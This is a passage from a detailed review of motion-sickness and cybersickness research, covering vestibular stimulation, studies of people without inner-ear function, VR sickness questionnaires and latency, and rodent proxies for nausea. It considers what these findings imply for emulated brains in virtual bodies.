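The opposite currents also help to rule out other explanations. *Chewing gum reduces visually induced motion sickness* points out that both random currents and currents synchronized with a moving scene can reduce sickness, and that such currents cause itching and tingling. A random current does not correct the vestibular signal, but it might make the brain rely on that signal less. If Allred and colleagues had tested only the helpful current, they could not have ruled out that it worked in this way or by distracting people. But reversing a current leaves it just as strong and probably just as distracting, so if either explanation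 were right, both currents would have had about the same effect.

The experiment does less to rule out theories based on posture or eye movements. Vestibular signals drive reflexes that steady the body and the gaze, so the harmful current may have made people less steady or strained their eyes more. To exclude this, researchers would need to show that the currents change sickness even when head and eye movements stay the same. People could also adapt over the three visits, so in such a small group an uneven order of visits could affect the averages.

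Other experiments suggest that well-timed currents help. In *Dual opposing-phase galvanic vestibular stimulation modifies perception of coriolis cross-coupling*, Pradhan, Cevette and colleagues (2024) delayed sickness in people tilting their heads on a rotating chair. *A review of parameter settings for galvanic vestibular stimulation in clinical applications* describes a trial by Gutkovich and colleagues on sailors prone to seasickness. The sailors sat blindfolded in a rotating chair while a current opposed the signals from its rotation. On later voyages they reported fewer symptoms than sailors given a sham current. No current was running at sea, so the benefit must have come from a lasting change, perhaps in what their brains expected or how strongly they responded to conflict.

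The vestibular signals of an emulated brain would come entirely from software. The sled experiment is relevant because it changed the signals in a living person's vestibular nerve without changing the ride, and this changed how sick the person felt. However, the sled moved on every visit, so the experiment does not show that false signals can sicken someone who is sitting still. Currents may nevertheless be able to do so. Pasquier, Denise and colleagues (2019) gave 22 students currents lasting 38 or 76 minutes as a possible treatment for anxiety. They note in *Impact of Galvanic Vestibular Stimulation on Anxiety Level in Young Adults* that the technique can itself cause nausea.

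### People without working inner ears

If vestibular conflict causes motion sickness, people with no vestibular signal should be hard to make sick. In 1931 the Swedish researcher Sjöberg hoisted three deaf young women up and down with a crane, and none became ill. Four dogs that had been sick in the crane no longer got sick there after he removed their inner ears.

*Symptomatology Under Storm Conditions in the North Atlantic* (Kennedy, Graybiel and colleagues, 1965) describes a test in which ten men without useful vestibular function and twenty men with normal inner ears sailed from Nova Scotia to the island of St. Pierre. The sea was calm and hardly anyone felt ill, so the researchers waited on the island for a storm before sailing back. On the return trip, their small, round-bottomed ship, which had no stabilisers, met waves of about 40 feet and rolled by an estimated 40 degrees or more.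 Fifteen of the twenty men with normal inner ears vomited and the other five felt moderately or severely unwell, even though nine of the twenty had a history of unusual resistance to motion sickness. Some of the experimenters became too ill to take their measurements.

None of the ten men without vestibular function vomited. One wrote down "slight nausea" but later said it was "cerebral" and not in his stomach, and another reported gas. All ten were drowsy after two in the morning, which Kennedy and colleagues attributed to the hour. Drowsiness can also be a symptom of motion sickness, so the voyage is better evidence of protection from vomiting than of immunity to every symptom.

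The voyage also gives evidence about fear. The ten men were very anxious on the first evening. They refused to go to bed, secured themselves to chairs and tried to play cards. If fear alone could cause seasickness, some of them should have been sick. Many of the other men recorded no fear in their diaries until their sickness had eased.

The same ten men had earlier made head movements in a room that rotated at up to 20 turns a minute, and none developed motion sickness. Only three of the twenty with normal inner ears completed the fastest stage with very minor symptoms. Similar volunteers took part in flights that produced short periods of weightlessness. In the National Deaf Life Museum's *Zero-G Experiments*, one of them, Don Peterson, recalls "a wonderful feeling (for us LD subjects, anyway)". LD stood for "labyrinthine defective", the researchers' term for people whose inner ears did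 not work.

### Exceptions to the immunity

Later studies found that the protection is not always complete. Murdin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2014), in *Motion sickness in migraine and vestibular disorders*, tested eight patients whose vestibular function had failed on both sides. They spun each patient at 72 degrees per second in a chair tilted 18 degrees from upright, and stopped after 20 minutes or when the patient became moderately nauseated. All eight lasted the full 20 minutes, but five had at least mild symptoms. The other three had none, while everyone in the study's other groups had some.

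Murdin and colleagues suggest two reasons for these symptoms. The clinical tests mainly examine the horizontal canals, so some patients may still have had working otoliths. The lights were also on, so the patients could see the room going round. Both explanations fit conflict theory, because a visual signal or a weak vestibular signal can still differ from what the brain expects.

Partial loss of vestibular function seems to give partial protection from motion sickness. In *Labyrinthine lesions and motion sickness susceptibility*, Dai, Raphan and Cohen (2007) asked people to roll their heads from side to side while rotating, until the nausea became intolerable. People with damage to both inner ears made about 40 head movements on average, and people with normal inner ears about 14. The patients still had some vestibular function, since their reflex for moving the eyes against the head was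 of normal strength, but they lacked much of their velocity storage, the process by which the brain keeps estimating a rotation after the canals' signal has faded. Across all the tests, people whose estimate faded faster could make more head movements (r = 0.94). However, that correlation pools patients with healthy people who were each tested eight times, and repeated testing could have changed both measures without one causing the other.

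Studies of visual motion have less consistent results. Cheung, Howard and Money (1991), in *Visually-induced sickness in normal and bilaterally labyrinthine-defective subjects*, seated people with their heads at the centre of a sphere three metres across and dotted on the inside. The sphere turned at 30 to 60 degrees per second. Nine people with normal inner ears had symptoms in 21 of 27 trials. Six people without vestibular function had no symptoms when the sphere's motion simulated rolling sideways or pitching head over heels.

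In *Importance of the vestibular system in visually induced nausea and self-vection*, Johnson, Sunahara and Landolt (1999) also used a moving scene, but had people nod their heads while watching it. They compared 15 people with normal inner ears, 18 who had lost one inner ear to surgery and 6 who had lost both. Nausea was less common in both surgical groups. *On labyrinthine function loss, motion sickness immunity, and velocity storage* (Maruta, 2024) cites the study as evidence that people can still get sick in this way after surgeons cut the vestibular nerves. A table in the same review lists the surgery as causing "no change" in susceptibility, which is hard to reconcile with the lower rate of nausea in the 1999 study. John Golding's 2016 review also treats the immunity of people without inner-ear function as less than absolute.

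Nodding may explain why Johnson's patients could get sick while Cheung's did not. It produces neck signals that can conflict with a moving scene even without input from the inner ear. Johnson and colleagues found signs that patients rely more on vision and neck reflexes after losing inner-ear function. An emulation without a vestibular system might therefore still get sick if it moved its head and the scene responded wrongly.

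The experiment also shows that a strong illusion of self-motion (vection) is not enough to make someone sick. When the scene moved and their heads were still, the people without inner ears felt self-motion sooner and more intensely than the others did. Yet as a group they were less prone to nausea when they nodded.

### Long-lost, newly lost and lopsided signals

Most of the people in these studies had had time to get used to their loss, unlike someone whose brain still expects the missing signals. Suddenly losing the signal from one ear also creates a false sense of turning, because the brain detects turns from the difference between the two vestibular nerves. If the left nerve stops firing while the right one continues, the brain interprets the imbalance as a continuous turn to the right. This causes violent vertigo and often nausea, which usually ease as the brain compensates. Losing the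 signal from one ear could therefore be worse for the occupant of a simulated body than losing the signals from both.

Having one weak inner ear does not reliably protect people from motion sickness in the long term. Murdin and colleagues also tested 12 people who had had vestibular neuritis, a sudden inflammation or failure of the vestibular nerve on one side, 10 to 33 months earlier. These people were not clearly more resistant to motion sickness in the chair. Five said they had become more prone to it since the illness, and five said they had become less prone. Johnson's patients, who did seem to benefit, had completely lost balance function in one ear, whereas many of Murdin's had probably regained some. The two studies also used different kinds of motion, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

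Spaceflight removes part of the inner ear's signal in people whose inner ears are healthy. In orbit, the otoliths still respond when an astronaut accelerates but no longer register the steady pull of gravity. Allred estimates in Lucchesi's article that about 70 percent of astronauts have serious symptoms, including vomiting, even with medication. Maruta notes that seeing stationary surroundings protects people who tilt their heads on a rotating chair on Earth, but that in weightlessness head movements are more sickening with the eyes open than without vision.

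An emulation in a virtual world without gravity might feel the same nausea as a new astronaut, even if its simulated inner ears worked perfectly. We can infer little about this case from evidence that long-term vestibular loss protects people from motion sickness, because removing gravity from the world is different from removing the inner ear from the body.

### Predicting who gets sick, and when

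Predicting how quickly a given motion will make people sick is harder than telling a helpful current from a harmful one, which was all the sled experiment needed its model to do. Irmak and colleagues tested the subjective vertical model, a version of the observer model, and a "particle filter". The particle filter represents the brain's uncertainty with hundreds of simultaneous guesses about how the head is moving, and favours those that involve the least motion.

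The researchers checked the models against five kinds of motion. No experiment had tested all five in the same way, so they used the time people took to develop mild symptoms without nausea, along with other published comparisons, to estimate how sickening each was. The table shows their estimates, rescaled so that side-to-side motion equals 1.

| Motion | Time to mild symptoms | Relative sickness |
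|---|---|---|
| Tilting the head while rotating upright | Tens of seconds | 100 |
| Rotating about a tilted axis | About 2 minutes | 7 |
| Sliding from side to side | About 15 minutes | 1 |
| Moving up and down | No comparable figure | 0.5 to 2 |
| Rolling from side to side | More than 30 minutes | Less than 0.5 |

Each model failed in a different way. The particle filter came fairly close for rotations, predicting that tilting the head while rotating would be 27 times as sickening as rotating about a tilted axis, when the observed ratio was about 14. But it predicted no sickness from vertical motion, which causes most seasickness. The observer model wrongly predicted that vertical motion would be equally sickening at every frequency. The subjective vertical model fitted vertical motion well but predicted too much sickness from rolling.

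Irmak and colleagues traced some of these errors to how the models treat gravity. The observer model and the particle filter both keep its strength fixed. When a lift or a ship moves straight up, the whole change is therefore counted as acceleration, and the expected direction and strength of gravity stay the same. The subjective vertical model lets the estimated strength vary, and only that model reproduced the frequency pattern. Irmak and colleagues recommend combining this feature with a two-way link between the canals and the otoliths, so that each can correct the other.

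These models failed to predict how much sickness very different motions would cause. Allred and colleagues needed to predict only which of two opposite currents would help on one ride, so these failures do not undermine their result.

The 2023 test also does not show which individuals will get sick, because it used group averages. Irmak and colleagues warn that averages can hide relationships that exist within individuals, who differ in the frequencies that bother them most. *Personalizing motion sickness models* addresses this by estimating separate parameters for each person. It starts from a subjective vertical model in which vision supplies only the speed of rotation. That choice is based on a comparison of models in *The role of vision in sensory integration models for predicting motion perception* (Kotian, Irmak and colleagues, 2024).

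For now, how someone reacts to one sickening motion may be a better guide to how they will react to another. Among the twenty men with normal inner ears on Kennedy's ship, seasickness in the storm correlated at about 0.82 with performance in the rotating room and at about 0.53 with a questionnaire about past motion sickness. The group ranged from susceptible men to pilots and flight surgeons who almost never got sick, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. An emulation of a person who easily got seasick would probably inherit the tendency, at least at first.

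### Short rides and volunteers who can stop

Most of these experiments stop before anyone becomes very ill. Murdin's chair ran for at most 20 minutes, and people got off when they felt moderately nauseated. The experiments therefore measure how quickly sickness begins much better than how bad it becomes or how long it would last. People who know they get violently sick may also be less willing to volunteer.

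The storm voyage was an exception, because nobody could leave the ship for 28 hours. Most of the sick men had recovered by the time it docked, but the sea had also calmed, so we can't tell how much of their recovery was due to adaptation.

Other people can easily observe vomiting, but the chair experiments relied on participants' ratings of how they felt, which expectations can influence. A patient may know that inner-ear damage is supposed to prevent seasickness, and someone receiving a current may guess from the sensation of movement whether it is meant to help. Researchers can reduce this problem by using sham currents and not telling participants which current they are getting, but they can't hide from a patient that his inner ears have failed.

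## Virtual reality experiments and surveys of cybersickness

Unlike the currents in the sled experiment, a headset changes what people see, while the inner ear still responds to the head's real movements. Researchers can therefore easily create a mismatch in hundreds of people, but they cannot use a headset to remove the vestibular signal or replace it with a false one. The software behind an emulated body could do either. Headset sessions are also short, with most of those described here lasting 5 to 20 minutes.

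### Scores that mix nausea with other complaints

Most researchers measure cybersickness with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, which Robert Kennedy and colleagues published in 1993 for trainee pilots. People rate 16 symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), usually after a session and often before it too. Researchers then add up the ratings in three overlapping groups of seven symptoms. The nausea group includes nausea, stomach awareness and increased salivation; the eye-strain group includes headache and blurred vision; and the disorientation group includes dizziness and vertigo. According to *Reducing cybersickness in 360-degree virtual reality* (2021), the nausea sum is multiplied by 9.54, the eye-strain sum by 7.58 and the disorientation sum by 13.92.

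A "nausea score" therefore need not involve any nausea. Someone with moderate stomach awareness (2), moderate salivation (2) and no nausea (0) scores

(2 + 2 + 0) × 9.54 = 38

which is about the average rise in one of the experiments below. The Virtual Reality Sickness Questionnaire has a different problem. It keeps nine of the 16 symptoms and leaves out the nausea group, although *Cybersickness in Virtual Reality Questionnaire (CSQ-VR)* (2023) notes that nausea symptoms are the second most frequent kind in cybersickness. A low score on it is no evidence of a settled stomach.

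Questionnaires filled in afterwards also miss how symptoms change during a session. To track these changes, researchers ask for a single number every minute or so, often on the Fast Motion Sickness Scale, which runs from 0 to 20 or, in many recent studies, from 0 to 10. Studies differ in what the number measures. In the 360-degree study, people rated their nausea, whereas *Slide to Report* (2026) describes the scale as a measure of overall discomfort. Repeating the full questionnaire during a session works less well, because it takes time and, as *Peripheral Teleportation* (2025) warns, may lead people to report more symptoms if they sense what the experimenters expect.

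Cybersickness and seasickness have different dominant symptoms. *Cybersickness* (Gallagher and Ferrè, 2018) reviews studies in which headset users scored highest for disorientation, then nausea, then eye strain. People at sea score highest for nausea, then eye strain, then disorientation. Astronauts also score highest for nausea, while people in flight simulators score highest for eye strain. A headset user with a high total score may therefore be mostly dizzy, while a ferry passenger with the same score is more likely to feel nauseated.

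### A fairground ride for 263 headset owners

For *Beyond the Lab*, Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues (2026) tested 263 people at home through the Virtual Experience Research Accelerator (VERA), an online platform that runs experiments on participants' own headsets. The participants, who had no virtual body, sat still and watched a virtual fairground ride from one of its carts. The cart spun and pitched while the ride's whole platform turned, and the motion sped up every 30 seconds for up to eight minutes. Participants rated their sickness from 0 to 10 every 30 seconds. A rating of 10 meant severe sickness, such as nausea leading to vomiting, and ended the ride.

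Almost half of the participants (130) gave a rating of 10, which ended the ride, typically after about four minutes. Only four people quit while the ride was moving. Counting drop-outs alone would have missed nearly all the sickness, because the rules took the sickest people off the ride before they needed to quit. The ratings may exaggerate the sickness a little, since anyone who wanted to stop could choose 10.

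The ride came from a laboratory experiment on 30 people, reported in *Do Not Immerse and Drive?* (Zielasko, Rehling and colleagues, 2025). The researchers stopped the ride when a participant's rating reached 7, which happened for 16 of the 30. The table compares the average rise in each questionnaire score. The "points" columns undo the multipliers to recover the underlying sums of ratings.

| Symptom group | Remote: score | Remote: points | Laboratory: score | Laboratory: points |
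|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 56.0 | 5.9 | 37.5 | 3.9 |
| Eye strain | 32.9 | 4.3 | 20.0 | 2.6 |
| Disorientation | 72.2 | 5.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |

The remote scores are higher partly because those participants could stay on the ride until they felt worse, and because they filled in the questionnaire straight afterwards. The laboratory group filled it in about 15 minutes after the ride had started, when some had begun to recover. Before multiplication, nausea scores highest in both groups, and disorientation overtakes it in the remote scores only because it has a large multiplier. The contrast between ships and headsets is more reliable because researchers apply the same multipliers to both.

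We can't tell from these results how many people get sick in ordinary use. Gallagher and Ferrè put the share of users with symptoms at 20 to 80 percent, a wide range that mostly reflects differences between programs and definitions. The fairground ride was built to make people sick, and the researchers said so in the recruitment notice. But all the remote participants owned headsets, and people who become violently ill in virtual reality are unlikely to buy one. The analysis included only 263 of the 912 people who completed the first questionnaire.

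Gottsacker and colleagues' study is more useful for comparing individuals. Their statistical model included age, sex, experience of virtual reality, past nausea from screens and expectation of sickness. Women's total scores rose about 12 points more than men's. The rise was 0.65 points smaller for each extra year of age, so a 50-year-old's score would rise about 13 points less than that of an otherwise similar 30-year-old. Neither difference would help much in predicting one person's reaction, because rises varied widely around the average of 58 points, with a standard deviation of 41. Women and men gave similar ratings during the ride, so the sex difference may lie in particular symptoms or in how people fill in the questionnaire. Some earlier studies found more sickness in older people, while a meta-analysis found almost no relationship with age.

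Expectation was the most consistent predictor. Each step towards expecting to feel sick went with an extra rise of about 11 points. People who often get sick have reason to expect it, and the model could only roughly adjust for this. But Gottsacker and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people about side effects increased their cybersickness, while a positively worded warning did not. An emulation that remembered reading about cybersickness might bring the same expectation into its virtual body.

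### After the headset comes off

Zielasko and colleagues kept their 30 participants in a quiet room after the ride, which lasted at most eight minutes. Average sickness ratings returned to their starting level within 45 minutes, but questionnaire scores took about 90 minutes to match those from a separate day of rest. A substantial minority got worse before improving, and some had their worst symptoms as late as 90 minutes after the ride. Gottsacker and colleagues point out, however, that the nausea scores showed no such late peaks. Participants also made more errors on a memory task than on the day of rest.

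The stress hormone cortisol rose by at least 2.5 nanomoles per litre in 70 percent of participants and stayed raised throughout the observation period. Participants did not wear a headset on the rest day, so some of the hormonal response could come from the novelty or excitement of the ride.

The slow recovery fits Oman's model, in which past conflict continues to cause nausea for a while. If an emulated brain has the same delay, repairing a faulty virtual body would not bring immediate relief.

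### Looking for sickness in the eyes and the brain

An emulated mouse could not report how sick it felt, so a reliable physical sign of nausea would be valuable. Heart rate and sweating look unpromising on their own. *Mazed and Confused* (2024), a study of people walking through a virtual maze, found that neither heart rate nor skin conductance correlated significantly with sickness ratings.

*Gaze Under Strain* analysed 19 people who stood still for about 20 minutes while steering through a virtual landscape with a game controller and their heads. As a person's discomfort rose, their gaze rested on each spot for less time, and this relationship grew stronger as the session went on. The effect was small, and the analysis could not fully separate discomfort from fatigue because both build up with time.

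Demirseren and Adhanom (2026), in *How Early Can You Tell?*, used the same 19 people to test whether early eye movements could predict later discomfort. They measured how widely the gaze wandered within each pause. People whose gaze became steadier in the first two minutes later had a steeper rise in discomfort, and this measure accounted for 45 percent of the variation between people in how steeply it rose. It did not distinguish people with high final sickness scores from those with low ones. With only 19 people, the 45 percent figure could be much lower in a new group.

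Scalp recordings have proved harder to interpret. In *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort Using Deep Learning Interpretability*, Yau, Center and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect discomfort from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the combined electrical activity of many brain cells. They played sounds to people in headsets and gave the networks the 0.8 seconds of EEG after each sound. In a dataset of 36 people, the networks were right only about half the time for people they had not trained on, no better than chance. Calibrating the networks with some of each person's own recordings raised accuracy to between 74 and 92 percent.

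That improvement is weak evidence that the networks detected discomfort, because each of the 36 people had a single discomfort rating for the whole session, so a network could succeed by recognizing the person. A second dataset of 29 people included some whose discomfort came and went. For them, the best average accuracy was 58 percent even after calibration, although accuracy reached 81 percent for one person. The networks also had to detect "general discomfort", which might be a headache or tired eyes rather than nausea. Researchers therefore have no dependable brain signature of nausea to look for in an emulation.

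### Travelling while the body stays still

In many virtual worlds, people travel by pushing a stick. The scene flows past as if they were walking or driving, which often produces vection, but the inner ear detects no matching acceleration and the legs do not move. Of the 19 people who steered through the landscape, 11 had total questionnaire scores that rose by at least 40 points, which Demirseren and Adhanom treat as moderate to severe. Three others enrolled but did not complete the study.

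If keeping the body still contributes to cybersickness, real walking should reduce it. Gallagher and Ferrè describe two experiments that tested this. In 2014 Llorach and colleagues found much more cybersickness when people used a game controller than when the system tracked their actual steps. In 2011 Peck and colleagues found no difference in cybersickness between walking freely, walking on the spot and using a joystick. The experiments used different equipment and scenes, so neither result refutes the other.

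Walking does not remove all cybersickness. *Mazed and Confused* reports lower sickness scores than an earlier study and suggests that real walking reduced the sensory conflict, but the comparison is weak because the people and tasks differed. Even with walking, 13 participants (36 percent) had an average sickness rating above 2, though such low ratings probably reflect discomfort more than nausea.

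Keshavarz and Hecht found in 2011 that scenes rotating about two or three axes caused more sickness than scenes rotating about one. Realistic graphics may not help. Gallagher and Ferrè note that sharper scenes could worsen the conflict by giving clearer evidence of movement that the inner ear does not detect.

### A scene that lags behind the head

A headset has to measure the head's position, draw the matching view and display it. By then the head has moved on. During a steady turn, the size of the error is simply

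head speed × delay = 100 degrees per second × 0.05 seconds = 5 degrees

If a person turns her head at 100 degrees a second and the display lags by 50 milliseconds, she sees the scene 5 degrees from where it should be, about the width of three fingers at arm's length. Part of this lag is the wait for the next picture. At 90 pictures a second, as in the Oculus Rift and HTC Vive of 2016, the wait can be up to 11 milliseconds, or 1.1 degrees at this speed. At 30 pictures a second, as in the first headsets of the 1960s, it can be up to 33 milliseconds, or 3.3 degrees.

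The scene also moves at the wrong speed, but only while the head is speeding up or slowing down:

speed error = head acceleration × delay

If the head takes 0.2 seconds to reach 100 degrees a second, it accelerates at 500 degrees per second squared, and a 0.05-second delay produces a speed error of 500 × 0.05 = 25 degrees a second. For a moment, the virtual room seems to swing along with the head. Once the turn is steady, the scene moves at the right speed but stays 5 degrees behind. When the head stops, the scene keeps sliding briefly until it catches up. Gallagher and Ferrè report that cybersickness increases when the scene moves in the same direction as the head, as a delayed scene does at the start of every turn.

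In 2003 Akiduki and colleagues exaggerated this kind of error. People wearing a headset followed a virtual ball around a room whose background moved twice as far as it should have when they moved their heads. They had significantly more symptoms during the session and immediately afterwards. But when the head turns at 100 degrees a second, doubling the scene's motion produces a speed error of 100 degrees a second for the whole turn, far more than a 50-millisecond delay does. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong response to head movement can sicken people, but not that a short delay is enough.

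A longer delay does not always cause more sickness. In 2016 Kinsella and colleagues continuously varied the delay in a headset and found that sickness depended on how often the delay rose and fell, not by how much. This may be because the brain can learn to predict a constant delay more easily than a changing one.

Delay would affect an emulation differently, because its sense of time depends on how fast the computer runs it. An engineer could pause the emulated brain until the next view was ready, which would remove the delay. But a brain running at ten times normal speed would experience a delay of half a second if its virtual body took the usual 50 milliseconds to respond.

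### Narrowing the view and handing over control

The edges of the visual field contribute strongly to vection, so hiding them during virtual movement might reduce sickness. In 2016 Ajoy Fernandes and Steven Feiner tested this on 30 people, each seated in a stationary chair. Their software gradually narrowed the view when the scene moved and widened it again when the scene stopped. People reported less sickness with the narrowing than without it, and it was subtle enough not to reduce their sense of being in the virtual place. Demirseren and Adhanom warn that such methods often trade immersion for comfort.

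Keeping part of the view still may also be enough to reduce sickness. *Peripheral Teleportation* describes a design that keeps the outer part of the user's view stable during virtual travel. In 2013 Chang and colleagues laid a grid over a virtual roller coaster and found that people had lower sickness scores than on the ordinary ride. The grid left the moving scenery visible, so the benefit did not depend on hiding it. The grid may have helped because people could judge their position against something stationary. Gallagher and Ferrè connect the result to the subjective vertical theory, since people can also use a grid to judge which way is up.

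According to Oman's model, people who lose control over their movement should get sicker, as passengers do. Comparing different games is a poor way to test this. *A symbolic machine learning approach for cybersickness potential-cause estimation* (Porcino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35 people who played either a racing game in which they controlled the acceleration or a flying game in which they did not. Nearly the same proportion reported discomfort in each game, seven of the 15 racers and eight of the 20 flyers. But the racing game also had more acceleration and more complicated controls, either of which could have offset the benefit of control. The researchers also trained software to rank the causes of discomfort. For new players of the racing game, the simpler version of this software scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so its rankings deserve little weight.

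Dong, Yoshida and Stoffregen designed a better test in 2011. One person in each pair drove a car in a video game, and the other later watched a recording of the drive. Both saw the same motion, but the drivers were less likely to report motion sickness. This supports the idea that prediction protects people from sickness, although the researchers interpreted their measurements of head and body movement as support for postural instability theory. The experiment did not use headsets, but it would be easy to repeat with them.

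### Changing how much the brain trusts each sense

People exposed to the same sensory mismatch differ greatly in how sick they get, and most conflict theories do not explain why. Gallagher and Ferrè suggest that the difference depends partly on how quickly the brain changes the weight it gives to each sense.

As in Oman's model, the brain gives less weight to a noisy sense. In symbols:

estimate = w × visual signal + (1 − w) × vestibular signal

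The weight w is between 0 and 1 and rises as vision becomes more reliable relative to the inner ear. Experiments on monkeys and people support this. When Fetsch and colleagues made a moving pattern of dots less coherent, their subjects relied more on vestibular signals to judge which way they were heading.

Suppose a person sits still while a virtual room turns around her at 50 degrees a second. Her inner ear signals no rotation. If w, the weight her brain gives to vision, is 0.2, her brain estimates that she is turning at 10 degrees a second. If w rises to 0.8, the estimate is 40 degrees a second, and she has a strong sense of turning. Gallagher and Ferrè argue that making this shift quickly resolves the conflict before sickness develops, while a slower shift leaves the person vulnerable. After the session the weights have to shift back, which could explain why some people feel unsteady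 in the real world.

The account predicts that people who rely heavily on the inner ear should get sicker and those who re-weight quickly should get less sick. Brain scans support it indirectly, since visual motion reduces activity in vestibular areas and vestibular stimulation reduces it in visual areas. The lower scores of older headset owners would also fit if older people depend less on vestibular signals, as Monteiro and Liang (2025) argue in *The Exhausted Brain Theory*. But the one direct comparison that Gallagher and Ferrè cite went against the prediction about re-weighting. In 2004, Balter and colleagues repeatedly stimulated people's inner ears with electric currents and found that those who got carsick adjusted as quickly as those who did not. Gallagher and Ferrè reply that the currents did not create a conflict with vision, so the experiment may have tested the wrong ability.

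Re-weighting also does not make the signals agree. In the example, the eyes and the inner ear still differ by 50 degrees a second whatever the value of w. So the account works only if nausea depends on the conflict after weighting, and Gallagher and Ferrè give no equation for this. If they are right, an emulation with fixed connections might still get some relief, provided that its existing circuits could change the weights through their activity alone.

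### When the seen body is not the felt body

Besides conflicts over movement of the whole body or head, a virtual body can have limbs that do not match the wearer's own. In 2010 Maria Sanchez-Vives and colleagues showed people a virtual hand that either copied the movements of their hidden real hand or moved independently. When it copied them, people tended to feel that the virtual hand was theirs, and misjudged their real hand as closer to it. When it moved independently, the illusion was much weaker. The experiment concerned ownership and felt position, not nausea. People on the fairground ride got very sick without any virtual body.

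Mirrors can create a similar conflict. In 2005 Candida McCabe and colleagues had people put one limb on each side of a mirror, so that the reflection of the visible limb seemed to replace the hidden one. When people moved the two limbs in opposite directions, they saw both moving together. Foell, Bekrater-Bodmann and colleagues (2013) recount in *Sensorimotor Incongruence and Body Perception* that 66 percent of people reported an unusual sensation at some stage. When the conflict was greatest, 59 percent did, and six people (15 percent) reported pain, which they all rated below 2 out of 10.

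McCabe and colleagues proposed that the brain produces pain as a warning when a movement does not have the expected result, much as it produces nausea when signals from the eyes and inner ear conflict. If so, a badly matched virtual body might cause pain as well as nausea. The evidence for this is weak. *Pain and Reorganization after Amputation* (2022) notes that the percentage of people reporting pain differed by only 3 points, and critics argued that the questions might have been leading.

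Foell and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 people who did not know what to expect. About a third felt that they had an extra limb when the mirror and their movements conflicted. Only two people reported pain when moving their arms and one when moving their hands, and pain was no more common than without a mirror. In *Moving in an Environment of Induced Sensorimotor Incongruence Does Not Influence Pain*, Wand, Szpak and colleagues (2014) looked for a subtler effect by pressing on the forearms of 35 people until it began to hurt. The average pain threshold was 33 newtons per square centimetre after conflicting movements and between 31 and 33 after the other movements, a difference that chance could easily explain.

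Of these mirror studies, only the one by Foell and colleagues included a specific question about nausea, which they combined with dizziness. Its intensity did not differ significantly between conditions. That suggests that conflict about the limbs is a weak cause of nausea, but the test was very short. Each trial lasted 40 seconds, and the arms moved in opposite directions for only the last 20. In Oman's model, even the fast filter would have reached less than 5 percent of its final level by then:

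1 − (1 + 20/60) × e^(−20/60) ≈ 0.04

His volunteers with prism goggles did eventually get sick at a desk, but the conflict had much longer to build up. In a fairer test, people would keep their heads still for half an hour while using an avatar whose arms didn't follow their movements, and would be asked about nausea separately from dizziness.

Even then, the volunteers' real arms would still send normal signals from their muscles and joints. In an emulation, software would supply both the sight of the arm and the sense of its position. A fault could make the two agree with each other but contradict the brain's command to move. A headset alone cannot reproduce that conflict in a person with a working body.

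## Animal studies of the brain pathways for nausea

Headset experiments show what kinds of mismatch make people sick, but little about which brain cells turn a mismatch into nausea. In animals, researchers can destroy a small region of the brain or switch on a single type of cell and see what changes. But animals can't report nausea, so each result depends on how reliably the sign that researchers use in its place indicates nausea.

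### Signs that stand in for nausea

Cats, dogs, ferrets, shrews and monkeys vomit, which is easy to observe. But the best genetic tools for controlling particular brain cells work in mice, and neither mice nor rats can vomit, so researchers usually test them for flavour avoidance instead. They let a thirsty animal drink something with an unfamiliar taste, then spin the animal or inject it with a drug. If it drinks less of the same liquid a few days later, they infer that the treatment made it feel sick.

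Avoidance and illness do not always occur together. Fox, Corcoran and Brizzee (1990), in *Conditioned taste aversion and motion sickness in cats and squirrel monkeys*, point out that amphetamine and scopolamine can cause avoidance at doses that produce no other sign of sickness, while some poisons that make animals ill apparently do not cause avoidance. In their experiment, squirrel monkeys learned to avoid an almond-flavoured drink after injections of lithium chloride, a gut irritant, but never vomited or looked ill. The monkeys may have felt nausea too mild to make them vomit, or the injections may have put them off the drink for some other reason. Fox and colleagues concluded that researchers would need to find bodily changes that reliably accompany nausea before they could treat avoidance as a measure of it.

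An animal may also avoid a drink out of wariness rather than disgust. A disgusted rodent gapes and rubs its chin. In *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion-induced malaise* (2021), Machuca-Márquez, Sánchez-Benito and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for these signs in their mice. The summary of the final version, *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion sickness-like behavior in mice* (2023), replaces "aversion" with "avoidance".

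Clay-eating, a common sign of nausea in rats, is less dependable in mice. In *Bidirectional Modulation of the Claustrum–Postrhinal Cortex Circuit Alleviates Motion Sickness in Mice*, Jiang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) rotated mice for two hours a day on four days, and the mice did not eat significantly more clay. The researchers still classed the males as motion sick because they moved less and scored higher on an index that adds up droppings, urination, raised fur and trembling. But frightened mice also show these signs, and two hours of rotation might well frighten them.

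Reduced movement is also ambiguous, since an unsteady animal may stay still without feeling ill. After being spun, Jiang and colleagues' mice covered less ground than usual in an open box but swam as far as other mice in a tank, where the water supported them. The researchers suspect that spinning had upset the mice's balance. That seems plausible, although a mouse in deep water has a stronger reason to keep moving.

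Spun mice also get colder, which researchers can measure precisely with an implanted sensor. But temperature can change independently of the other signs. In *The Neural Mechanism of Motion Sickness Alleviation by Anticipatory Sound*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) played warning sounds to mice before spinning them. These mice ate more afterwards than mice given no warning, but their temperature fell just as far.

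These signs are still useful. Hu and colleagues note that drugs that nauseate people reduce appetite and cause flavour avoidance in rodents, and that anti-nausea drugs can block these reactions. A result is most convincing when several signs agree and when animals that can vomit show the same pattern.

### Three routes into the brain

The area postrema can detect toxins and hormones because the barrier that keeps most chemicals in the blood out of the brain is weak there.

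Signals from the gut travel mainly along the vagus nerve. Certain cells in the gut lining detect irritants and release serotonin, which stimulates nearby endings of the nerve. The nerve carries the signal to the area postrema and a neighbouring relay, the nucleus of the solitary tract. Hu and colleagues report that cutting the vagus below the diaphragm stops nausea and vomiting caused by copper sulphate and toxins from *Staphylococcus* bacteria, but not by motion.

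The inner ear sends motion signals to the vestibular nuclei, which connect directly to the nucleus of the solitary tract and the parabrachial nucleus.

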